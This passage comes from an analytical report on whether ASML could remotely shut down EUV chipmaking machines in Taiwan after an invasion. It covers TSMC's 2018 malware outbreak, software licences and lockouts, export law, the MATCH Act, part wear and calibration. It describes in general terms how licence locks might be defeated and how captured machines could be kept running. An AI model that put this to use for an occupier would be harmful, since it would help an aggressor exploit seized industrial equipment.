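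ASML's experience during the coronavirus pandemic suggests how closely customers guard that permission. In early 2020, travel bans kept its specialists from visiting fabs, so they guided engineers on site through headsets with cameras. Customers had resisted this before. ASML's engineers could not even take a phone or computer into a customer's cleanroom because chipmakers fear for their trade secrets, according to Microsoft's *ASML redefining customer support with mixed reality technology*. In *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020), an ASML manager described a camera there as "very taboo". ASML completed its first full service job by headset on 20 March, after discussing the customer's concerns.

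The episode also shows a limit of the data connection. ASML had been using secureWISE for about 15 years by then, but it still needed someone to work inside the machine, whom a specialist could watch and instruct. Both accounts draw on managers who look after DUV machines, but chipmakers are unlikely to be less cautious about their EUV machines.

In an invasion, a remote shutdown could depend on who controls the server that manages ASML's access. TSMC's staff can let ASML in as long as they run the server, but an invader who captures the fab and its passwords could use the server to keep ASML out.

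### The 2018 outbreak and the SEMI E187 standard

A virus spread through TSMC's fabs in August 2018 after staff made a mistake while installing software for a new machine and then connected the machine to the company's network. TSMC (2018) gave this explanation two days after the outbreak began. The virus was apparently a form of WannaCry, which had attacked Windows computers around the world the year before. It infected more than 10,000 machines in Tainan, Hsinchu and Taichung, according to Security Affairs. Skybox Security reported that the affected systems crashed and restarted continuously.

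The outbreak began on the evening of 3 August. By 2 p.m. on 5 August, TSMC had restored about 80 per cent of the affected machines and expected to restore the rest the next day. In its annual report for that year, TSMC put the loss at NT$2,596 million (US$85 million) and admitted that its firewalls had not stopped the virus from spreading.

The WannaCry infection is evidence that software arriving with a supplier's equipment can stop large numbers of machines in TSMC's fabs, even when nobody intends it, and that TSMC can recover quickly when it has its own staff and working computers. But WannaCry was a common virus with known remedies, and none of these accounts mentions EUV machines among those infected. TSMC would find it much harder to remove a lockout that ASML had designed and built into the software that runs its own machine.

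TSMC responded by automating some decisions its staff had made. It told ITPro that people will always make mistakes and that it was introducing a mechanism that "doesn't require human intervention" (*TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry*, 2018). The annual report describes an automated system that blocks the installation of unprotected machines, and tighter firewalls and network controls between machines and between fabs. TSMC still lists these measures on its *Information Security* page, and it now also has malware detection software on its computers.

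TSMC also wanted its suppliers to build more secure machines. According to its *An Innovation Pioneer*, TSMC worked with SEMI from 2018 to set up a task force on the security of fab equipment. This led to the SEMI E187 standard, published in January 2022. Amano explained in *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards* that it sets minimum requirements for operating systems, network security, the protection of each computer in the machine, and security monitoring. Padmanabhan, in *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance*, counts 12 core requirements. For example, a maker has to use operating systems that still receive security fixes, and its machines have to support secure connections, control who can log in and keep logs. A companion standard, SEMI E188, requires suppliers to scan equipment for malware before they deliver it, and to scan the computers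 they bring in to repair it.

E187 applies to the computers in a machine that run Windows or Linux, according to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to SEMI E187*. It does not cover programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that control equipment such as pumps and valves, according to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E187*. SEMI's public descriptions of the standard do not mention a ban on remote access by the maker, a duty to tell the customer about every remote function, or a requirement that a machine keep working without a connection.

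All these measures guard mainly against intruders and infected files. If ASML put a lockout into a software update, the update would come from the right sender over a secure connection, and a virus scanner would be unlikely to flag it. TSMC could try an update on one machine before installing it on the others, but this would reveal a lockout only if something triggered it during the trial. TSMC's controls can keep ASML from sending anything new, but they offer much less protection against ASML code that TSMC has already accepted.

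### If the cable breaks

If fighting cut a fab's line to serviceNET while an EUV machine was printing wafers, the next scheduled download would fail, and ASML's computers would report that they had lost contact with the machine. ASML couldn't tell from this whether the cable, the server, the power supply or the machine itself had failed, or whether someone had unplugged it deliberately. In peacetime, ASML would telephone TSMC or send an engineer to look. In a war, it might lose contact with every machine in Taiwan at once and be unable to reach anyone by telephone.

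Once the machine is offline, ASML can't send it a stop command or an update either. Wu Cheng-wen's condition for a remote stop is that the machine be online.

If a machine stopped sending data, ASML could notice and report it missing, and the authorities could search for it. This would help a great deal against theft but do little against an invader who had seized a fab, since everyone would already know where the machines were and who held them.

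Whether an EUV machine keeps printing after losing its connection depends on whether its software contains a lockout triggered by the loss, and how long that lockout waits. A program can respond to isolation in any way its author chooses. The original version of the WannaCry virus, for example, tried to reach a particular web address before spreading, and stopped if it got an answer. Computers without internet access never got one, which in Skybox Security's view helped the virus spread through TSMC's network.

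No public document describes what an EUV machine does when its network link fails. Gerhardt called the network's speed and reliability crucial, but he was writing about performance monitoring, and his slides do not cover a failed link. ASML's support page, its job advertisements and the cybersecurity passages of its annual report do not address the question, and neither did Bloomberg's sources.

An EUV machine is very unlikely to stop as soon as it loses its connection, because TSMC would hardly accept the resulting losses from faults in another company's server. PDF Solutions says its server is available 99.904 per cent of the time, which leaves about eight and a half hours a year without a connection. It also mentions 98.5 per cent, apparently its target, which would allow five and a half days. ASML says that a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. At 2,000 euros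 a minute, eight and a half hours would cost about a million euros per machine, or more than 100 million euros a year for the hundred or so machines in Taiwan.

This reasoning does not rule out a lockout that takes effect after weeks or months without contact. Such a lockout would never affect a customer in normal use, and a time-limited licence could work the same way. TSMC could test for this by leaving one machine disconnected for long enough, though ASML could not monitor that machine during the test. ASML's programmers must know whether such a lockout exists, but the company has not published the answer.

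## Software licences, updates and the legal power to withhold them

A time-limited licence could stop an EUV machine weeks after it lost contact with ASML, but only if the machine itself checks the licence. Many licences are only contract terms. A customer who keeps using software after such a licence ends is breaking an agreement, but the software still runs, so the licence would not stop an occupying army. A technical licence is a piece of data, which engineers usually call a key, that the software checks for when it starts or when someone selects a function. Without a valid key, the software or function will not run for anyone. Companies often use "licence" for both, so the fact that ASML licenses its software to TSMC is no evidence that ASML can lock that software.

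### What ASML's terms of sale provide

ASML and TSMC have not published their contracts for EUV machines. The *General terms and conditions* on ASML's website cover its purchases, not its sales. But one set of ASML's sales terms became public after it offered a refurbished machine to Akoustis, a small American chipmaker, in November 2018. Akoustis later filed the offer, *Price Quotation* (2019), with the US stock market regulator. The machine prints with ultraviolet light of 365 nanometres, a longer wavelength than even DUV machines use, and its technology is decades older than EUV. However, the offer includes what ASML called its standard conditions of sale at the time. TSMC is a far more powerful customer than Akoustis and has surely negotiated its own terms.

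| Question | Answer in the Akoustis terms |
|---|---|
| Who owns the software? | ASML or its suppliers, even after the customer has paid for the machine |
| Does the licence expire? | The licence for the machine's software is paid-up and has no end date, but ASML also sells some licences for a fixed period |
| Can ASML revoke it? | Only if the customer defaults |
| Can the customer pass it on? | No, it covers one customer at one site |
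| Can the customer copy the software? | Only for backup and archives |
| Can ASML collect data from the machine? | Yes, remotely and automatically, for as long as the customer owns or operates it |

The quotation includes an "Operating License" that "legally permits" the customer to use the software and therefore the whole machine. This licence is a legal permission, but elsewhere ASML lists software keys that are plainly technical controls. With a special wafer table, the machine takes wafers up to 600 micrometres thick, and adding one of these keys raises the limit to 1,000. Another key switches on a program for measuring focus errors. The customer can order the program once for a whole site but needs a separate key for each machine.

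So ASML has used keys to withhold functions that a customer has not bought. Making the whole machine depend on a key would be a small technical step, but the quotation does not show that ASML did this. The keys are for optional extras, and none has an expiry date.

The terms mention licences for "a specified period of time" but do not name the products. They are most likely computational lithography software, which calculates how to adjust the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly on the wafer. The payment clause refers to "time-based usage" of these products in Asia. If such a licence lapsed, a fab would have trouble preparing masks for new chips, but its EUV machines could presumably keep printing with the masks it already had.

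An invader would not acquire a licence by seizing a fab, since the Akoustis terms forbid the customer to transfer it. But if TSMC survived as a company and ran the same fab under Chinese orders, it could argue that its licence was still valid. Because of the same rule, someone who bought a used machine from another owner would presumably have to get a licence from ASML, which supplied one to Akoustis with its refurbished machine. The machine might still run without one.

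ASML does not appear to have disclosed whether the software on its EUV machines needs a key to start, whether any such key expires, or whether a change of owner or a major repair requires a new one. The Akoustis quotation makes some sort of key likely and an expiry date on the basic licence rather unlikely, but it was for a second-hand machine for a small customer, and ASML might well treat its most sensitive product differently.

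### Updates and joint service contracts

Withholding updates is a weak way to disable a machine. Akoustis had the right to one free upgrade within two months of installation, and could then run the same version for the life of the machine. An EUV machine is much more complicated and gets regular updates, but old software does not stop working because a newer version exists. The lack of updates would matter most when something else changed, for example if a replacement part of a newer design needed newer software.

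ASML could do more harm by sending an update than by withholding one, because an update can contain a lockout. But no file can come in over the data connection unless the fab allows it, and after an invasion the fab might refuse. A cautious planner would therefore install the lockout in peacetime and leave it dormant. That would mean either telling TSMC, ASML's largest EUV customer, or hiding a serious defect in its machines.

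TSMC would be better placed than most customers to notice. According to the Taipei Times, its joint service contracts let it do some of its own maintenance and give it access to its machines' system, though the extent of that access is not public. Makers of industrial equipment commonly divide access into levels. An operator can start and stop jobs, a maintenance engineer can run tests and change settings, and only the maker can issue keys or new software.

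If ASML divides access in this way, TSMC's engineers could easily disable a machine, for instance by erasing its settings. They could also undo anything done by someone with the same rights, but they could not release a lockout that required ASML's own credentials. An invader who captured the engineers and their passwords could therefore reverse whatever TSMC had done in a hurry, but not necessarily what ASML had done.

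TSMC could make a stronger lock of its own by storing essential information, such as a password or the settings for each chip layer, only outside Taiwan. The lock would fail if anyone had left a copy in the fab, and it would be awkward in peacetime because the engineers need that information every day.

TSMC can very likely stop its EUV machines from a control room without ASML's help. Even the old machine for Akoustis came with an interface that let the fab's central computer halt further processing after a fault and carry out what ASML called "numerous remote control functions".

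### A hypothetical licence

As an illustration, suppose that an EUV machine needs a 30-day licence, which ASML renews over the network. ASML renews it on 1 March, and the connection fails on 11 March. The machine keeps printing for another 20 days, then stops on 31 March. With a permanent key, losing the connection would not stop the machine. If ASML had only a stop command, it would have to send the command before the connection failed, and staff in the fab could then restart the machine and keep it offline.

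In practice, a maker would renew the licence well before it ran out. If a licence lasts L days and the maker renews it every R days, a machine that loses contact has between L − R and L days left on its licence. With a 30-day licence renewed weekly, that would be 23 to 30 days.

The lower figure, L − R, is also the longest interruption that cannot stop the machine in peacetime, so ASML would want it to be long. But any margin that protects TSMC from an accidental interruption also gives an invader at least that many days.

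During those days, the fab could finish some of the wafers already in progress, but it would not have time to start and complete new ones. The invader's engineers would also have time to study the lock while the machine was still working.

### What could defeat a lock

Resetting the machine's clock might make an expired licence look valid, if the software relies on that clock. Software makers have known this trick for decades and can guard against it, for example by having the program store the latest date it has read. Changing the date would not undo a lockout triggered by a message.

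Restoring an old copy of the software could remove a hostile update and bring back erased settings. The Akoustis terms allow backups, and TSMC very likely has them. But the machine may not accept an older version, and the old calibration data may no longer fit if parts have changed since. A backup also wouldn't help if it already contained the lock, as it would if ASML had built the lock in from the start, and restoring it wouldn't extend an expired licence.

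Replacing the computers that control the machine would be harder. The new computers would need software, and engineers would need the source code to change it properly. ASML presumably has the only complete copy. If each key works on only one computer, the replacement would also need a new key. Even a permanent key could then become useless after an ordinary hardware fault, so whether keys expire matters a little less than it seems to. Writing software to replace ASML's entirely would probably take a large team years.

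It might be easier to find the part of the program that checks for the key and disable it. The difficulty depends on how ASML has protected the code, especially whether the machine runs only software that carries ASML's digital signature. China has capable engineers, and after a successful invasion they would have more than a hundred machines to practise on, enough that they could ruin a few. A well-made lockout would probably hold for weeks or months. Relying on it for years would be rash, though by then missing parts would matter more.

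### Who could lawfully order or forbid a shutdown

Under the Akoustis terms, ASML can suspend service to a customer who pays late and repossess a machine that is not fully paid for. It keeps legal title to machines in Asia until it receives the full price, but only so that it can recover them after a default. No clause entitles it to switch off a machine that the customer has paid for.

The terms protect ASML much more if it withdraws support than if it shuts a machine down remotely. ASML is not liable for late or missing deliveries caused by war, embargoes or acts of government. This would protect it if it stopped sending parts to Taiwan, but the wording covers failures to act, not actions such as a remote shutdown. For machines outside the United States, ASML specifies Dutch law and a court in Rotterdam. The terms also exclude compensation for lost production, although a court might refuse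 to apply that exclusion to deliberate harm.

TSMC's consent would remove most of the legal difficulty. As the owner of the machines, TSMC can ask ASML to stop them, and the two companies could agree in advance who would make the request if TSMC's managers were under arrest or unreachable. Taiwan's government could presumably order TSMC to make it. It is not publicly known whether the companies have such an agreement. If they do, it would be good evidence that the reported ability is more than a service function that someone happened to mention to officials.

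The Dutch government's powers come mainly from export law. In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* ("Answer from Minister Sjoerdsma"), Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 15 June that the leading legal framework for the Netherlands is the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. He wrote that under it, Dutch policy does not single out countries, the government judges each application on its merits, and export control is not the same as an export ban.

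This system gives the Dutch government strong power to block exports. If a fab in Taiwan came under Chinese control, the government could refuse licences for parts and software without first passing a law against China. But it could not force ASML to send a stop command by refusing a licence. To compel a shutdown, it would need another legal basis, such as emergency legislation. Otherwise it would have to rely on ASML's cooperation, as it apparently did when it accepted the company's reassurance. A lockout sent as an update would also be software leaving the EU, so ASML might need a licence to send it, though the government could presumably grant one quickly.

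Washington also claims authority over ASML. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can restrict goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which ASML's machines depend on. A company that disobeys risks fines, seizure of assets and loss of that technology, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The United States has already restricted Dutch machines unilaterally. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licensing to two DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, matching limits Washington had imposed the year before, Reuters reported.

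These American rules are also prohibitions, so they could stop ASML from helping a captured fab, but they would be an odd way to make a Dutch company send a command to a machine in Taiwan. The US government might have more direct influence over PDF Solutions, the American company whose system carries ASML's commands.

Governments could also issue conflicting orders. According to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration told American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. European governments ordered companies to resume, and Washington gave up within months. The Dutch and US governments would be much more likely to agree after an invasion of Taiwan, but a few days of legal argument could delay a stop command until it could no longer reach the machines.

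### The MATCH Act

American legislators have been trying since April 2026 to make allies restrict servicing as well as sales. Their bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, deals mainly with DUV machines and other equipment already in China. Dutch and Japanese companies can still service equipment in Chinese fabs, including equipment they could no longer sell there, while their American competitors cannot. The bill's supporters consider this a security gap and unfair to American companies.

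The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, gave allies 150 days to match American controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they did not, the United States would impose the controls itself. The bill defined servicing to include calibration, repair, diagnosis, training, troubleshooting and updates to software or firmware (the basic software inside a component), whether done remotely or on site. This covers almost everything ASML would stop doing if it withdrew support, apart from supplying parts, which the bill covered separately.

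Because the definition counted a software update as servicing, ASML might have needed a licence even to send an update that locked a machine in a fab under the ban. The US government would have had good reason to grant it.

It is also unclear whether the ban would have applied to a captured fab in Taiwan. The original text covered advanced fabs in "countries of concern", a list that included China, Hong Kong and Macau but not Taiwan, and Washington would be reluctant to describe an occupied Taiwan as part of China. The text also covered any fab, anywhere, that certain Chinese companies owned, controlled or directed. If Beijing put SMIC in charge of TSMC's fabs, the ban would seem to apply. If it left TSMC's managers in place under military supervision, that would be less clear, and Washington would probably need a new rule.

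A milder substitute for the bill in mid-April still required licences for servicing but no longer told officials to refuse them, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to *MATCH Act* (2026) on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. A June amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept the distinction between exports to the most important fabs, which faced a presumption of denial, and servicing, which only required a licence.

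The Dutch government was not satisfied. In his answers of 15 June, Sjoerdsma described the servicing rules as carrying a presumption of denial. He may have had the Senate's text in mind, since he noted that the two chambers were working on separate versions. He warned that without a licence, companies might no longer be able to maintain even machines they had already delivered. He objected mainly to the bill's extraterritorial reach, because the Netherlands holds that each country is responsible for its own laws. He also said that broad measures could cut chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position, but that the government shared its partners' general concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology.

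A member of parliament had also asked whether a servicing ban could expose ASML to claims for breach of contract. Sjoerdsma answered this question together with several others and did not address the point. Under terms like those for Akoustis, the clause on acts of government would give ASML a good defence. When asked about European measures against foreign extraterritorial laws, Sjoerdsma said that European law offered several, but he would not speculate about using them.

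A Dutch minister took the objections to Lutnick and members of Congress later that month, according to *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* (Sterling and Alper). In October ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

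The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. Supporters had attached it to the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill by late August, when conservative groups wrote to House leaders asking them to keep it in the final text, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. The House had passed its own defence bill in July. On 5 December, Congress was still trying to include the measure and hoped to hold the final vote before its end-of-year recess, according to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* ("US Congress pushes MATCH Act").

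## How long an isolated EUV machine could print usable chips

Even if ASML's software contains no lockout, a captured EUV machine would deteriorate once the company withdrew its support. Bloomberg's sources expected this to happen "quickly", according to the version of the story printed in the Taipei Times, and analysts quoted by The Register that week said the same. A machine that needed a new part every few days would be nearly worthless to an invader, but one that needed a part every six months could print chips for a long time if the invader had plenty of spares.

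Suppose an invader holds a fab in Taiwan with electricity, chemicals and trained staff, and its EUV machines are cut off from the outside world but not locked by their software. How long they could print usable chips would depend on how fast their parts wear out, how many spares are in the building, and how low a chip quality the invader will accept.

### The parts that wear out

Lithography equipment has to withstand strong ultraviolet light, plasma, gas flows and stray particles, according to *Semicon equipment lifetime* (2024), a web page by the Dutch research organisation TNO. In an EUV machine, these conditions are harshest inside the light source. *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020) says that the laser that hits the tin droplets, the generator that produces them and the collector mirror largely determine how much of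 the time the source can work.

The table sets these beside the slower-wearing parts. Where it says "probably", the entry is an inference from how the machine works.

| Part | Symptom of wear | Interval | Who replaces it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector mirror | Less light, so printing slows | Roughly four to eight months to lose half its reflectivity | Fab or ASML staff | ASML and its suppliers |
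| Droplet generator | Droplets stray or stop, so the light becomes unsteady or fails | No current public figure | ASML staff, and probably TSMC's | Probably only ASML and its suppliers |
| Drive laser | Power drops or becomes unsteady | No public figure for its parts | Mostly ASML staff | TRUMPF, a German company |
| Vacuum and hydrogen systems | Pressure or gas flow drifts, and more tin reaches the mirrors | No public figure | Probably fab staff, ASML or the pump's maker | Probably specialist industrial firms |
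| Stages and sensors | Layers no longer line up, or the image blurs | No public figure, but probably years for the large parts | Mostly ASML staff | ASML and its suppliers |

The collector mirror's wear is the best documented. *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources* (Panici and Ruzic, 2023) explains that stray tin condenses on the mirror as a film that absorbs EUV light. In much of the older fleet, fabs swapped the mirror about every 24 days, and each swap stopped the machine for up to 24 hours. If that were still the normal interval, "quickly" would be fair.

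ASML has since greatly slowed the contamination. Panici and Ruzic compare ASML's measurements from 2016, which showed the collector mirror losing about 0.4 per cent of its reflectivity per billion pulses of light, with later ones showing a loss of about 0.04 per cent. According to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, an ASML engineer reported a 10 per cent loss in 2021 after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days. If the loss continued at that rate, the mirror would reach 50 per cent, the point at which the industry considers it worn out, in about 230 days.

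More powerful light sources may wear their mirrors faster. For a 500-watt source, Panici and Ruzic assume a loss of 0.08 per cent per billion pulses:

50% ÷ 0.08% = 625 billion pulses

625 billion ÷ 50,000 pulses per second ≈ 144 days

ASML says its latest commercial sources fire 60,000 times a second, not 50,000. If each pulse does the same damage, the two estimates shrink to about 120 and 190 days. These are extrapolations, and ASML may well have improved the mirrors again since, but they put the interval at months rather than weeks.

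The machine can also keep running with a worn collector. The collector delivers less light, so each wafer needs a longer exposure to give the photoresist the same dose. Losing half the light roughly halves the number of wafers per hour. TSMC replaces the collector at that point because an idle or slow machine costs it a lot of money, but an invader with no replacement could keep using the worn one. At the 2021 rate of wear, a collector would lose 80 per cent of its reflectivity in about a year, and the machine would then print at perhaps a fifth of its normal speed.

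Tin can also build up unevenly. It can drip from the walls onto the collector mirror, which lies face up near the bottom of the chamber, and one bad drip could reduce the light more than weeks of gradual buildup. Patchy contamination can also spoil the image. TSMC holds a patent on rotating the collector so that the tin spreads more evenly and the image degrades more slowly.

Fabs can clean some mirrors and use them again. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) calls the collector an expensive consumable, and AIP's *In-situ cleaning technique improves extreme ultraviolet lithography efficiency* (2022) reports that chipmakers remove it and clean off the tin with hydrogen plasma. If the cleaning equipment is in Taiwan and the invader has people who can use it, the same mirrors could be reused several times. Cleaning cannot restore a mirror once fast-moving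 particles have eroded its reflective layers. AIP also describes an experimental method for cleaning the collector inside the machine. This could make the collector last indefinitely, but a fab would have to fit it to a machine that ASML did not design for it.

### The rest of the machine

The droplet generator may be the part most likely to stop a machine without warning, because the source makes no light without a steady stream of tin. TSMC's engineers clearly know something about replacing it. *Replacement and refill method for droplet generator* (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a TSMC patent, describes swapping one generator for another at a temperature of at least about 150°C. Keeping the parts hot presumably saves time, since the tin has to be molten before the source can run. The patent doesn't prove that TSMC does this in its fabs, and the method is no help once the last spare has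 failed. ASML does not appear to have published how long its current generators last.

TRUMPF's drive laser is more reliable. In Schilling's interview *The reliability of our products is crucial*, the company's head of laser service put the laser's availability at more than 99 per cent and said his department's work was mostly prevention, not repair. TRUMPF trains ASML's employees to do over 95 per cent of the servicing, and its own specialists do the rest. TRUMPF had a spare parts centre in Taiwan and was investing in a technical centre at its site there to repair its products in large volumes. An invader who captured these facilities would gain parts and test equipment, though the stock might cover only a few months of normal demand. The most difficult repairs would still depend on people who could leave.

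The laser is hard to replace with anything else. In EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), TRUMPF still calls its carbon dioxide laser the workhorse of chip production and credits growing laser power with raising the light source's output from 250 to 600 watts. TRUMPF has also developed a successor that should be easier to service, but it would help the invader only if machines in Taiwan already had it.

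The vacuum pumps and hydrogen supply are less specialized, and China makes both kinds of equipment, although a pump of the wrong size or cleanliness would be of little use. These systems matter mainly because they keep tin off the mirrors. The mirrors also need active cooling because heat makes their thin layers mix, and hydrogen cools poorly if the flow is wrong. A fab that let the gas system drift out of specification could ruin a collector long before it would normally need replacing.

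Far less tin reaches the projection mirrors and the stages. But the light reflects off about ten mirrors in turn, so small losses compound. If each mirror lost 2 per cent of its reflectivity, about 18 per cent less light would reach the wafer. No fab could produce a substitute for Zeiss's mirrors.

The stages and sensors fail in more varied ways. ASML says that its lithography systems produce data from over 100,000 sensors and actuators (parts that move or adjust something). Most are probably unimportant individually, and a machine can presumably keep working despite a few failures. A worn wafer clamp or a faulty position sensor is more serious, because the machine may keep printing at full speed but put the pattern in the wrong place.

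An EUV machine's basic structure should last for decades. ASML says about 95 per cent of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still running, but ASML has had to redesign some of their electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts because suppliers had stopped making them and experienced engineers had retired. An isolated fab would face the same problems much sooner. It would also lose access to ASML's repair system, which reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and ASML's own factories.

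### What current availability implies

Even with full support from ASML, the EUV fleet was available slightly less than 90 per cent of the time in 2022, according to SemiWiki, which had discussed the figures with ASML. The NXE:3600D, then the newest standard model, reached about 93 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for DUV machines. Chen's summary of ASML's figures for mid-2021 gives EUV availability ranging from 75 to 95 per cent.

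The most recent public figures are for High-NA machines, which are newer and less mature. Their availability was 84 per cent in July 2026, and ASML aimed for 90 per cent by the last quarter of the year and 93 per cent in the longer term (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). ASML was trying to reduce both planned maintenance and unusually long stoppages. Intel said in 2026 that the availability of its High-NA machines met its expectations.

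A machine with 93 per cent availability is out of action for about 25 days a year. Those days include the maintenance that keeps it going, so the figure doesn't show that it would run for 340 days without any. But it does limit how often major faults can occur. If every stop took 24 hours, there could be only one every two weeks.

A simple formula shows what slower repairs would do:

availability = U ÷ (U + D)

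U is the average time the machine runs between stops, and D is the average length of a stop. If stops last 12 hours on average, availability of 93 per cent means a stop after every 159 hours of running, or about once a week. If losing ASML's help made each repair take five times as long, availability would fall to 73 per cent, and at ten times as long, to 57 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but slow repairs alone would leave a great deal of working time, whereas a fault that nobody on site could repair would stop the machine for good.

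ASML's account of its support in Arizona gives some idea of how common such faults are. First-line engineers work on the machine, while second-line engineers, who each specialise in certain modules such as the stages, study the data and step in when the first line gets stuck. One second-line engineer says his local team resolves about 95 per cent of issues without calling on ASML's regional network. If a machine had one issue a week, about every five months it would have an issue the local team could not resolve alone. If such issues arrive at random, half the machines in a fleet would have had one within a little over three months.

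In one respect, that comparison makes an isolated fab look more capable than it would be, because the local team in Arizona consists of ASML employees with access to ASML's parts and records of past faults. ASML also says that its EUV machines still rely heavily on human expertise, although it uses artificial intelligence for diagnosis. But an issue that needs outside help doesn't always put a machine out of use. An engineer in Taiwan who can't get a new circuit board might take one from another machine.

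TSMC's engineers would probably do better than most other customers' engineers. The company has long serviced its machines jointly with ASML. Shilov reports that TSMC makes 30 times as many EUV wafers as in 2019 with ten times as many machines, and links this to the company's own improvements, which shortened servicing and reduced breakdowns. Faster models and more orders presumably explain some of the gain too. Another TSMC patent covers a system that senses tin on the collector and adjusts the gas flow to reduce it. All three patents concern the light source, where wear is fastest, so they aren't evidence that TSMC could rebuild a stage or realign the projection mirrors.

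### How the machine stays in calibration

A machine whose parts all work can still print scrap. The errors that matter most are in overlay, focus and dose. Overlay errors put a layer in the wrong place. Focus errors blur the pattern, and can occur when a speck of dirt under the wafer lifts part of it. Dose errors expose the photoresist to too much or too little light, making lines too wide or too narrow.

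All three can drift even if nothing breaks. Mirrors and masks warm up and change shape slightly, clamps wear, and the light source ages. The fab corrects for this in a repeating cycle.

1. Before exposing a wafer, the machine locates marks from earlier layers and measures the height of the wafer's surface. From these it calculates where to place each exposure and how to keep it in focus.

2. Sensors in the machine check the image. In the NXE:3600D, a sensor on the wafer stage measures aberrations (distortions from the optics) at several points in a single scan, according to Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*. The machine uses the measurements to adjust itself. It also monitors the light and corrects the dose.

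3. After the fab has developed the pattern, a separate instrument measures how well it lines up with the layer beneath and whether it was in focus. ASML sells one called YieldStar. A further measurement after etching shows the final position and size of the features.

4. Software turns these measurements into corrections for each exposure and sends them to the lithography machine, which applies them to later wafers.

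5. From time to time, engineers print test wafers and compare them with a stable reference. This reveals slow changes and keeps different machines in agreement, since one machine may print a layer on top of another machine's work.

Fab engineers can handle the routine part of this without ASML staff on site. They choose which wafers to measure, watch the trends, adjust dose and focus, and take a machine out of production if its results look wrong. The loop of measurement and correction runs between instruments and machines in the fab, so an air gap should not break it. But it needs ASML's software, and a fab could lose the automatic corrections if a time-limited licence for that software expired.

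Replacing a major part is much harder. Each stage, sensor and mirror has its own small errors, which the machine's stored settings compensate for. A new part has different errors, so someone has to measure them and create new settings. That may require service software, reference masks or test equipment that only ASML's staff normally use. TSMC has not disclosed how much of this its own engineers can do. They can probably do it for parts they change often, such as the collector. Without help from ASML and Zeiss, a fab would be more likely to give up the machine than to replace a projection mirror.

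The tolerances leave little room for improvisation. Maas and colleagues put the NXE:3600D's limit for overlay between two matched machines at 1.1 nanometres, and the overlay achievable on real products at 1.7 nanometres. The limit for the newer NXE:3800E is 0.9 nanometres, in the list of models in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. If the machine's error and the errors from all other steps are independent, their squares add:

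1.7² = 1.1² + (other errors)²

The other errors then come to about 1.3 nanometres. If poor calibration doubled the machine's share to 2.2 nanometres, the total would rise from 1.7 to about 2.6 nanometres. A chip designed for 1.7 nanometres might then fail, while an older design with more generous margins might still work.

An isolated fab could avoid part of the problem by printing all the EUV layers of a wafer on one machine. If that machine always shifts the pattern by the same amount in the same direction, the layers still line up with each other. The EUV layers would also have to line up with the layers from DUV machines, which limits the benefit, and tying each wafer to one EUV machine makes production less flexible.

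### A machine that runs and a machine that pays

Chipmakers judge a process by its yield, the share of chips that work. Small losses at each layer compound into a large loss overall. SemiWiki's figures suggest about 20 EUV layers for a 3-nanometre process and ten or more for a 5-nanometre one. Suppose that poor calibration spoils some chips at each EUV layer, independently of the other layers, and that nothing else goes wrong.

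| Chips that survive each EUV layer | Yield with 20 layers | Yield with 10 layers | Yield with 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent | 60 per cent | 77 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 35 per cent | 59 per cent |

A commercial fab whose yield fell from 82 to 36 per cent would need more than twice as many wafers to make the same number of good chips, and its customers would go elsewhere if they could. But a government that wanted chips for weapons or AI might accept the cost. It could also switch to a simpler product with fewer EUV layers, if the fab had the masks for it. A machine could therefore remain useful to the Chinese government long after it stopped being commercially viable for TSMC.

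Low availability does not necessarily mean low yield. In July 2026, when High-NA machines were available only 84 per cent of the time, Intel was shipping processors made partly with them. Its yields matched those from standard EUV machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). A machine that keeps breaking down can print well between breakdowns if its calibration is good. It is more dangerous for an isolated fab if a machine runs smoothly for weeks while its overlay drifts, because the fab might not learn the full extent of the damage until it tests the finished chips months later.

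### Taking parts from a hundred machines

An invader who held a hundred EUV machines could strip some for parts to keep others running, whereas the owner of a single machine has to stop when an irreplaceable part fails.

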